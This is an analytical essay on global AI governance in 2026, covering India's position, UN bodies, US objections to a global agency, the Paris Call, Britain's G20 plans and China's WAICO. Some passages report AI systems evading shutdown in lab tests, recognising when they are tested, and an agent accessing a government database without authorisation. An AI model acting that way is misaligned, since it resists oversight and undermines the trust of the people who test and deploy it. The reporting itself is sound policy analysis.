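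India's domestic rules are similarly permissive. The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the electronics and IT ministry published in November 2025, propose no general AI law. They rely on existing laws, such as those on data protection and information technology, and on voluntary commitments by companies. They also call for a national database of AI incidents and a group of officials to coordinate policy across ministries. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint", which favours responsible innovation over caution when other things are equal. Singh told the Geneva meeting that the guidelines embody "AI for All", meaning inclusive growth that does not stifle innovation.

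The government has spent more on access than on regulation. In March 2024 the cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, roughly $1.25 billion at the time, and set aside 44% of it for compute. The programme has since far exceeded its original target of 10,000 processors. At the programme's hourly rate, renting 1,000 processors for a month costs a startup about 47 million rupees, or around half a million dollars. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup, used the programme to train a model with 105 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and presented it at the summit.

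The 38,000 processors are useful public infrastructure, but they would not get India to the frontier. If all of them were H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed and did nothing else, they would need about two years to match the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The government seems to accept this. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes India's strategy as pragmatic because it builds on services in 22 languages and on digital public infrastructure, the country's shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange. India is not trying to make every layer of the technology itself. For India, then, the right to build models mainly means having models that work in Tamil or Marathi and that no foreign government can switch off.

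### What the New Delhi summit produced

The AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Nolan (2026) notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that it was also the first in the Global South. The Bletchley meeting was closed to the public and dealt with risks. Brookings reports that India let in 300,000 people and describes the summit as more of a trade show than a policy conference.

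The main document was a short declaration with seven pillars, which the organisers called *chakras*. Each pillar came with something for countries to use or join.

| Pillar | What came with it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Wider access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | Copying successful uses of AI from one region to another |
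| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note | A shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Pooling research capabilities |
| Access for social empowerment | An exchange platform | Sharing knowledge about adoption |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | Preparing workers and officials |
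| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | Lower energy use and sturdier systems |

All of this is optional, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as reproduced by the Embassy of India, Belgrade. The signatories mostly "take note of" the items in the table, a phrase that in UN usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval. They promise no money, chips or computing time, even to spread access. During the summit, Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries, but the declaration does not mention it.

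The New Delhi declaration covers security in one short section, in which governments recognise the importance of security, of voluntary measures led by industry, and of "appropriate policy frameworks" that leave room for innovation. The declaration never uses the words "safety" or "risk", and it does not mention frontier models, testing before release, independent evaluation, incident reports or loss of control. India and many of the same governments had agreed at Bletchley in 2023 that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, so the declaration is a step back on this subject.

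The embassy lists 87 states, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsing the declaration, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. The embassy's list includes the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Iran and Israel. Sixteen of the 20 countries that launched the Finnish and Norwegian Call in September had also endorsed the declaration, so those governments evidently saw no conflict between wider access and stronger oversight.

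The American signature was the most surprising, since the United States had refused to join the statement from the previous summit in Paris. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the New Delhi meeting that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings suggests that Washington may be open to cooperation as long as it is voluntary and non-binding, which is probably right. India got both the United States and China to endorse the same AI text by asking neither of them to do anything, so the long list of signatories is weak evidence of agreement.

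The summit brought India itself more tangible benefits. Nolan's headline figure was $200 billion, while NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* quotes the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as saying that infrastructure commitments exceeded $250 billion. These are promises to build in India, so a laboratory in Malawi or Nepal would gain little unless India shared the capacity.

### How the UN got a panel and a dialogue

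The UN process that India favours goes back to October 2023, when Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. In their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), they considered an international AI agency but did not yet recommend one. They wrote that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. For the time being, they preferred a light structure to connect existing efforts.

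The experts' recommendations reflected caution, but also a comparison of seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley Declaration. The seven G7 countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries took part in none. An inspection agency would have done nothing for those 118 unless they also had a say in its rules. The experts therefore recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on standards, a network for building capacity, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN secretariat.

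Governments included plans for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created both by consensus in Resolution 79/325, which limits them to civilian uses of AI. The panel is to assess evidence, and the dialogue is to bring governments together with companies, researchers and civil society once a year, but neither can make rules.

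Anyone could apply to join the panel, and more than 2,600 people did. Guterres chose 40 of them, taking expertise, region and gender into account. No country could have more than two members. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed his list to three-year terms by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, so the consensus of the previous August had broken down before the panel began work.

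The panel's members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. Eight of them come from African countries, and the United States, China and Germany have two each. India's one member, Balaraman Ravindran, is a computer scientist who chaired the committee that drafted the country's AI guidelines. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Some members work for technology companies, including Google DeepMind and Salesforce. In Tech Policy Press, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued that the panel's first report did not establish its independence.

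### The panel's first report

The panel published a preliminary assessment on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. Much of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) supports India's argument. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but adoption in the Global South lags far behind. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model or take a meaningful part in governing it. The panel concludes that most UN members depend on systems they cannot "build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context".

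The panel's standard for access is higher than the one in India's slogans. It found that giving people AI tools does not bring equal benefits, because the gains also depend on data, skills and institutions that many countries lack. A health ministry with a free licence for a diagnostic model may still be unable to use it safely if nobody has tested it on local patients.

But the panel also reports findings that supporters of an inspection agency can cite. It says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according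 to a United Nations press release (2026).

Supporters of an agency could reasonably argue that the condition the advisory body set in 2024 now holds, since the risks look more serious and a handful of companies control the systems that create them. The panel takes no position. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the General Assembly told the panel to be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and that the panel's co-chairs declined to make recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

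### What happened in Geneva

The Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. Sessions covered AI's opportunities, the gap between countries, safety and human rights. The Dialogue made no decisions, although Singh called it "a deciding forum". Its mandate, which Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes, is to discuss cooperation, share good practice and help close digital divides.

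The outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw "emerging convergence" in four areas: AI holds promise if countries build capacity as well as access; gaps in compute, skills and institutions persist; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone. States did not negotiate this text line by line, so it commits them to even less than the New Delhi declaration does.

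India can still count the meeting as a success on priorities. In the consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues also report that several people at a later expert discussion saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, though others found the talks abstract. Funding is also missing. In its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress.

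The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the next session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. India plans to press there for transparency, equity and wider sharing of AI resources. It may not get many more opportunities, because the General Assembly has so far authorised only that one further session and states would have to agree to continue.

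### Power and consent

If a developer in California were about to release a model that its own testers considered dangerous, the UN panel could describe the danger in its next report, provided the company had published enough information. Governments could then express concern at the next Dialogue. Neither body could demand the test results, delay the release or penalise the company afterwards.

The schedule makes this worse, because ten months separate the Geneva and New York sessions. The panel cites research finding that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks would be roughly three to six times as long by the time delegates met again. Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, made the point at the General Assembly in September: "AI is not waiting for our institutions to catch up." Prokerala's *India backs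 sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports that he wanted common safety requirements for the most capable models.

India replies that governments are more likely to join a treaty, and to obey it, if they helped to write it. At the same General Assembly, John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, warned that badly governed AI could leave developing countries dependent on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere". Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, said the Global South could not just be a place to put data centres while others made the decisions.

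A company facing strict rules at home could move some of its work to a country outside the agreement. India and Malaysia are both attracting very large data centres, and an agency would eventually want access to them. It would also need importing countries to enforce any trade penalties. Governments that regard the agency as a club of rich states would have little reason to help with either.

Even if many states consent, a UN process still needs the consent of the few that host frontier developers. India's argument is therefore strongest for rules on how people use AI, where chips go and what happens in data centres around the world. It is weaker for the training of frontier models, because two governments could regulate most of it between them. A UN process that runs on consensus also gives each of those governments a veto.

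Defenders of the Dialogue answer that it was never supposed to regulate anyone by itself. The Global Network Initiative reports that the moderator of an event with the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, argued that shared norms, standards and meetings could provide direction while regulation followed. The OECD's definition of an AI system had that kind of influence, but only because the EU was already writing a law. Someone still has to write a law for frontier AI.

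The order India proposes is the more serious difficulty. Singh said capacity gaps must close "first". Taken literally, this would postpone common safety rules until developing countries had the laboratories, staff and compute to judge them, which could take many years even with generous funding. Under a milder version, countries would train evaluators while negotiating what the evaluators should test. The Finnish and Norwegian Call already offers every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation, and India could ask its signatories to fund that offer.

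### Indian calls to do more on safety

Indian ministers do talk about harm from AI. Modi spoke at length about children and deepfakes at the G7. In September Jaishankar co-chaired a session with Greece on AI and maritime security, where he warned about AI being used for reconnaissance and to map weaknesses, according to Prokerala's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026). These are cases of people misusing AI. In their speeches, Indian ministers hardly mention the possibility that developers might lose control of their own systems, the concern that moved Støre and Stubb to act.

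Some Indians want their government to go further. Three days before the Finnish and Norwegian launch, *The door is open* (2026), a commentary in the Hindustan Times, urged New Delhi to take the opportunity to shape AI safety, for India's benefit and as an example to other emerging economies. It called for legislation and identified three ways Indian lawmakers could act immediately. This conflicts with the national guidelines, according to which no general AI law is needed.

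The Strategic Foresight Group in Mumbai proposes a compact on extreme AI risk that would suit India's diplomacy fairly well, because states could negotiate it at the UN without accepting foreign inspectors. India could also act on its own by seeking a place for its AI safety institute in the international network of testing institutes, which has no South Asian member.

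## The case against a global agency

India accepts the idea of common rules for AI, provided nearly every state helps write them. The United States government rejects rules from any world body, and its refusal matters more than any other country's because most frontier developers are American. Some scholars who favour international cooperation also doubt that a new agency is the right way to organise it.

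### What American officials said in 2026

President Trump's science adviser gave the fullest account of the American position in a speech in New Delhi in February. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance has to fit the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He also complained that the UN's Global Dialogue, then still five months from its first session, kept up an atmosphere of fear.

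When that session opened in Geneva in July, the United States took part only at working level. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty.

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that his government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also said the people who once warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all", according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). Finland and Norway had launched their Call the day before without an American signature, according to Hallas's *Twenty-nation coalition calls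 for global oversight body on AI* (2026), so the speech was the closest thing to an American reply.

Kratsios was more measured at the Security Council the next day. He said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). His warning suggests that Washington objects even to exploring an institution, which is all the signatories of the Call had promised to do.

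Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, describes the administration and its allies as isolated in opposing government ground rules. But in June, 34 other nations signed an American statement that favoured growth.

### Sovereignty

Voters can remove a government that regulates badly, but not the staff of an international agency. If such an agency delayed an American model that later turned out to be harmless, the Americans who lost out couldn't vote the responsible officials out. Countries also differ in how much risk they will accept for faster growth, and a single world standard would override some of those choices.

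Kratsios told the governments in New Delhi that putting their own people first did not mean joining efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". This objection applies to nearly every design for a global agency, because the agency would either lack the powers to be useful or govern people who never elected it.

But states have joined international bodies without accepting every rule in full. A member of ICAO, the aviation organisation, can depart from a standard if it notifies the others. The United States lets foreign inspectors into its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the law Congress passed to implement the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from taking samples abroad. Those exceptions weaken the treaty, and an AI agency with similar ones might miss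 many violations. Still, the precedent is a better argument for bargaining hard over terms than for staying out.

Other countries also have sovereignty to protect. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, the Center on International Cooperation reports. If governance is purely local, the people affected by an AI system will often live in a different country from those who govern it.

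### Innovation

Kratsios cited nuclear power as a warning, describing it as a foundation for abundance that fearful governments abandoned. The harm from excessive caution is easy to miss, because safety reports on a technology rarely include the patients who died because a drug it could have found sooner arrived three years late. Kratsios added that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

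Part of the argument about competition is that a fixed audit cost burdens small developers more than large ones. If an international audit cost $20 million, it would add 1% to the spending of a developer with a $2 billion budget but take the whole budget of a start-up with $20 million. Rules that apply only above a high capability threshold avoid most of this problem, because no start-up of that size trains a frontier model. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does not avoid it, because its registration rule would cover even small clusters.

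Nuclear power is a poor example of what an international agency does to an industry. American utilities began cancelling reactors in the 1970s, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island turned much of the public against the technology. The IAEA caused none of this. France came to get most of its electricity from nuclear power while international inspectors visited its civilian plants. Kratsios himself said in New Delhi that lack of trust holds back AI adoption in the United States and that policy frameworks are needed to earn it.

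The heads of two companies he wants to protect from new rules disagree with him. At the Security Council meeting, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common ways to measure capabilities and for rapid reporting of incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems to verify what models can do.

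If regulation protects market leaders, as Kratsios says, we should expect them to ask for it, so their support is weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei had also called on companies to slow down and give independent evaluators complete access. Those measures would be expensive for Anthropic, but they would still leave it with fewer competitors.

### Influence for rival governments

Kratsios hardly touched on China's role in such a body. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says more bluntly that Chinese companies have tried to use international bodies to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It also complains that these bodies have promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct.

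In a body where each state has one vote, China could assemble a majority from governments that depend on its loans and technology. Tanner and colleagues report that twenty-nine countries have already signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Such a majority could write standards that suited Chinese products or press for inspections mainly in California. Inspectors might also take home what they learned. Kratsios hinted in New Delhi that Chinese developers already copy American work, so the administration is unlikely to want Chinese government experts in an American data centre.

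This is the most practical of the three American arguments, and the hardest for supporters of an agency to dismiss. Voting rules can deal with part of it. The IAEA's board always includes the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and a country can turn down individual inspectors. The United States could demand the same terms from an AI body before joining.

A country that refuses to join an agency also loses the chance to campaign for its own candidate to lead it. Zhao Houlin, a Chinese official, led the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, for eight years. In 2022 the United States, as a member, campaigned for an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to succeed him, and she beat a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25.

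China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council against a technological clique that would force countries to take sides, and against powers he did not name that were seeking "digital hegemony", according to ABC News. His complaint mirrors the American one, in that each government suspects the other would use common rules to lock in an advantage.

### American technology instead

The US alternative is to sell countries what they need to run AI themselves. Under the American AI Exports Program, which Trump set up by executive order in July 2025, groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models, security tools and applications. The government then helps finance and promote the packages it selects. Trump had already dropped a Biden-era rule that limited chip exports to many countries, including India.

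The two officials who accompanied Kratsios to New Delhi from the State and Commerce departments, Jacob Helberg and William Kimmitt, both handle economic business, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Kratsios used the summit to announce several additions to the programme:

- The National Champions Initiative lets a partner country's own AI companies supply part of a package. An Indian company's language model could, for example, run on American chips.
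- Export credit and development agencies, along with a new World Bank fund, offer money to developing countries that cannot afford the equipment.
- A Tech Prosperity Corps within the Peace Corps sends volunteers to help public services put the technology to use.

Kratsios calls the result "real AI sovereignty". He argues that no country can make everything itself, so a government gains more independence by owning good American equipment than by waiting for a complete national industry. Helberg calls this "innovation sovereignty", which he presented in June as a better path than controlling every layer of the supply chain (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

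He was speaking at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. The group has grown to 24 signatories since December 2025. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU joined in June. In September, the three countries and the European Commission signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call. Those governments evidently saw no need to choose between American technology and international oversight.

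For a country that mainly lacks compute, the American offer is more useful than the New Delhi declaration or the Call, since neither promises chips. But customers have to pay or borrow, and they get no right to see a developer's safety tests. They also don't always control the technology as fully as Kratsios suggested when he said of American infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours." In June, export controls made Anthropic withdraw two models, leaving customers worldwide without them for 18 days, as Rasser notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

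### The framework of June 2026

At home, the administration prefers rules for particular industries and uses. Frontier models are a partial exception. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary arrangement to give the government early access to these models.

Officials first use a classified process to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lead the work. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which companies can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

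Tanner and colleagues found that the order does not directly mention testing. It gives no purpose for the 30 days other than identifying covered models. CAISI, the institute with the most relevant experience, evaluates models under separate agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Its parent agency has only a consultative role under the order, and it is unclear whether the order's process will connect with CAISI's agreements.

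In practice, the government has relied on more than goodwill. The export controls on Anthropic's models came ten days after Trump signed the order, and OpenAI later limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concluded in October that the United States had a licensing system in all but name. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell how many models officials have examined or what they found.

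This record weakens the American case against oversight in general. Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax", yet his government wants to see the most capable models before the public does, and it has held some of them back. It can still argue that only Americans should supervise American companies. But the framework gives foreign governments nothing, and an agency in Nairobi or New Delhi cannot rely on an examination whose results are secret.

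### Cooperation without a new agency

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out the main scholarly doubts in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), which draws on the record of other international organisations. They accept that a central body can save effort and carry more political weight. But they worry that it would be slow and brittle, and that states would join in large numbers only if the rules were lax. Among other precedents, they cite global tariff talks. The first round took about eight months in 1947, while the round that began in 1986, with more than 120 participants, took over seven years. They conclude that an inadequate central institution could be worse than many separate ones.

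In *Global AI governance* (2024), Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argue that competition between states makes a powerful new institution unrealistic for now. They would rather strengthen the existing bodies and coordinate them better. The UN's advisory experts also stopped short of recommending an agency in 2024.

Existing bodies can move fast when governments want them to. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, IAEA members took five months to adopt a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. A similar agreement could cover AI incidents. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Either the OECD or the network of testing institutes could probably take that on.

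No existing body, however, has the right to inspect AI development. States would have to grant that right, and a government that would refuse it to a new agency has little reason to give it to an existing body. Membership is also a problem, since China and India belong to neither the OECD nor the testing network.

Critics also worry that an agency's mandate would not keep up with the technology. The Stimson Center observed after a Security Council debate in 2025 that many UN processes date from an era of telegrams. In 2019, for example, members of the chemical weapons treaty changed its lists of chemicals that trigger declarations and inspections for the first time, 22 years after the treaty took effect and only after attackers had used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The treaty's general ban already covered Novichoks, however, because its drafters had defined chemical weapons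 by purpose as well as by list.

An AI treaty could similarly state the harm it aims to prevent and leave thresholds to a technical committee. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, goes further and lets members tighten limits on listed chemicals by vote, without another round of ratifications. A treaty's rules therefore need not be frozen, but governments would have to give up some control over later changes, which Washington does not want to do.

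A weak agency might also make people careless. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous and the agency's tests catch half of them. The other five still reach the market, now with a certificate. If hospitals and power companies respond by using certified models for twice as many risky tasks, the agency has prevented no harm.

Something like this happened in aviation. The American regulator left much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff, and regulators elsewhere largely accepted the American approval. Two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft. The certification system that Robert Trager and colleagues propose for AI would depend on national regulators in much the same way. Models that can detect when they are being tested make the problem worse. An agency could reduce the problem by publishing what it tested and how many dangerous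 models its methods are likely to miss, though governments might not welcome such disclosures about a national champion.

### Which bodies the objections affect

Most of these arguments are stronger against an inspection agency than against other kinds of multilateral AI body.

| Objection | Scientific panel, forum or standards body | Inspection agency |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Weak, since members keep their own laws | Strong, unless states can attach conditions |
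| Innovation | Weak while standards are voluntary | Depends on how many developers the rules cover |
| Influence for rivals | Strong, since reports and standards can favour one side | Strong, with the added risk of leaked secrets |
| Existing bodies can adapt | Strong | Weak, since none may inspect AI developers |
| Frozen mandate | Moderate | Strong if the treaty fixes technical limits |
| False assurance | Moderate, if buyers treat a standard as a guarantee | Strong if inspections are poor |

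The American government seems willing to cooperate on AI where it can choose its partners or block what it dislikes, but not where a majority of UN members could set the agenda. It remains a member of the network of testing institutes, has agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents, and endorsed the non-binding New Delhi declaration. In the same month as that endorsement, however, it voted against the appointments to the UN's scientific panel, which cannot bind anyone either.

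## The case for starting with a smaller group of states

A few states that want common rules for AI can adopt them among themselves without waiting for the United States or every member of the UN. They can then find out whether the rules work and let others join later. France and China each gathered such a group in 2026. France's consists of governments and AI companies that signed a declaration on safety, while China's is a treaty organisation that mainly promises developing countries better access to AI.

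A small group of states is more likely to agree on a rule. As a rough illustration, suppose each government has a 95% chance of accepting a certain rule, whatever the others do. Ten governments would all accept it about 60% of the time, and fifty would do so about 8% of the time. With the 163 delegations that attended the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, the chance would be about one in 4,300. Real governments bargain and copy each other, so the actual odds are better, but large meetings often reach consensus by deleting whatever any participant dislikes.

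A small group's rules do not bind countries outside it, so they do little good if a dangerous model comes from one of those countries. Countries that join later also have to accept rules that the founders wrote, and India has complained about that kind of arrangement.

### The Paris Call for AI safety and security

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed the resulting text: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. So did four civil society groups: LawZero (Yoshua Bengio's research organisation),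 SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri (a French foreign-policy institute).

The declaration is open to new endorsements and sets no conditions for joining. The version published the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list of signatories but leaves out Sakana AI. France, Japan and the United Kingdom had not signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call when it launched in September. They may have found the Paris text easier to sign because it does not propose a new institution. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

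The first set of commitments is about testing. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They pay particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public collection of test methods. Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks.

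Developers' promise on outside testing is much weaker. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices and arrangements. Under those arrangements, developers mostly choose their own evaluators, and the promise allows them to keep doing so.

Developers promise fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down any model under their control, including during training and internal use. This fills a gap in the September Call, which called only for testing before release. But a shutdown mechanism only helps if somebody notices the problem and decides to use it, and the declaration does not specify what should trigger a shutdown. Developers also cannot shut down copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and several of the signatory companies publish such models. For these models, the developers only acknowledge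 the risk that users will remove the safeguards and the importance of addressing it.

Under the third set of commitments, governments, researchers and companies are to share information about serious cyber incidents, cases in which developers lose control of an AI system, and early signs of serious harm. They will also explore whether they need a "cooperation mechanism" for this. Suppose an agent that OpenAI is testing breaks into a hospital network in Oslo. OpenAI has promised in general terms to share the news, but it has no deadline. The signatories also haven't agreed on how to classify incidents, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that this one was not serious.

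If OpenAI kept quiet, an employee might speak up. Only the governments that signed promise whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation, and the US did not sign. An engineer at Mistral in Paris can therefore expect more from that promise than one at Anthropic in San Francisco.

The declaration has no clause on breaches. Nobody can suspend or fine a signatory that breaks its commitments, and no secretariat tracks what each has done. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This commitment has force in France, Finland and the Netherlands because the EU's AI Act applies there, but the Act would apply without the declaration. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both list verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian copy does not. This difference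 hardly matters in practice, because none of the copies makes anyone responsible for verification.

The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA) responded that the declaration lacks teeth, Stanciuc reports. CeSIA had helped organise the 2025 appeal for international red lines, and the Paris text contains none. The criticism is fair as far as enforcement goes. Macron presented the result more favourably, saying that everyone had made commitments on evaluation, alerts and developers' responsibility. A defender could add that OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models, while almost none of the governments that signed the September Call have companies on their territory that do. A promise from developers may change more than another promise from governments with no developer to regulate. But the companies would be more believable if they had also agreed to let somebody else decide when a test was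 appropriate.

### The British plan for the G20

Britain wants to take similar ideas to the G20, which includes the United States and China. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and seek shared global principles and standards. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026). Its leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026).

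EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the planned agreement, the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. These closely match the three sets of commitments in the Paris Call, which Britain has signed. The G20 would add the most important governments that have not signed the Paris Call, including India's.

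*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. Britain has some claim to the role because it hosted the Bletchley summit, which both the United States and China attended, and its AI Security Institute knows more about testing frontier models than most governments do. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both powers. Since the G20 works by consensus, either could block or weaken a text.

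Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing" and describes American reservations, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. Such a coalition would be a sensible fallback if the full G20 could not agree, but it would probably look much like the Paris Call.

The government also intends to seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This spares British companies from rules their rivals do not face, but it means Burnham may arrive in Manchester asking other governments for independent checks that British law does not yet require. The EU legislated first, and foreign developers must now follow its AI Act to sell in Europe.

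### China's organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it is based. The founders include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and Serbia. Eight more states, among them Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

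Xi Jinping, China's president, said WAICO answered the call of the Global South. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at the launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence gave WAICO some standing, although it is not part of the UN system.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. WAICO's two organs are a Council of member states, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat. The Council can create further bodies. It meets in plenary session once a year and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided at least two-thirds of all members attend.

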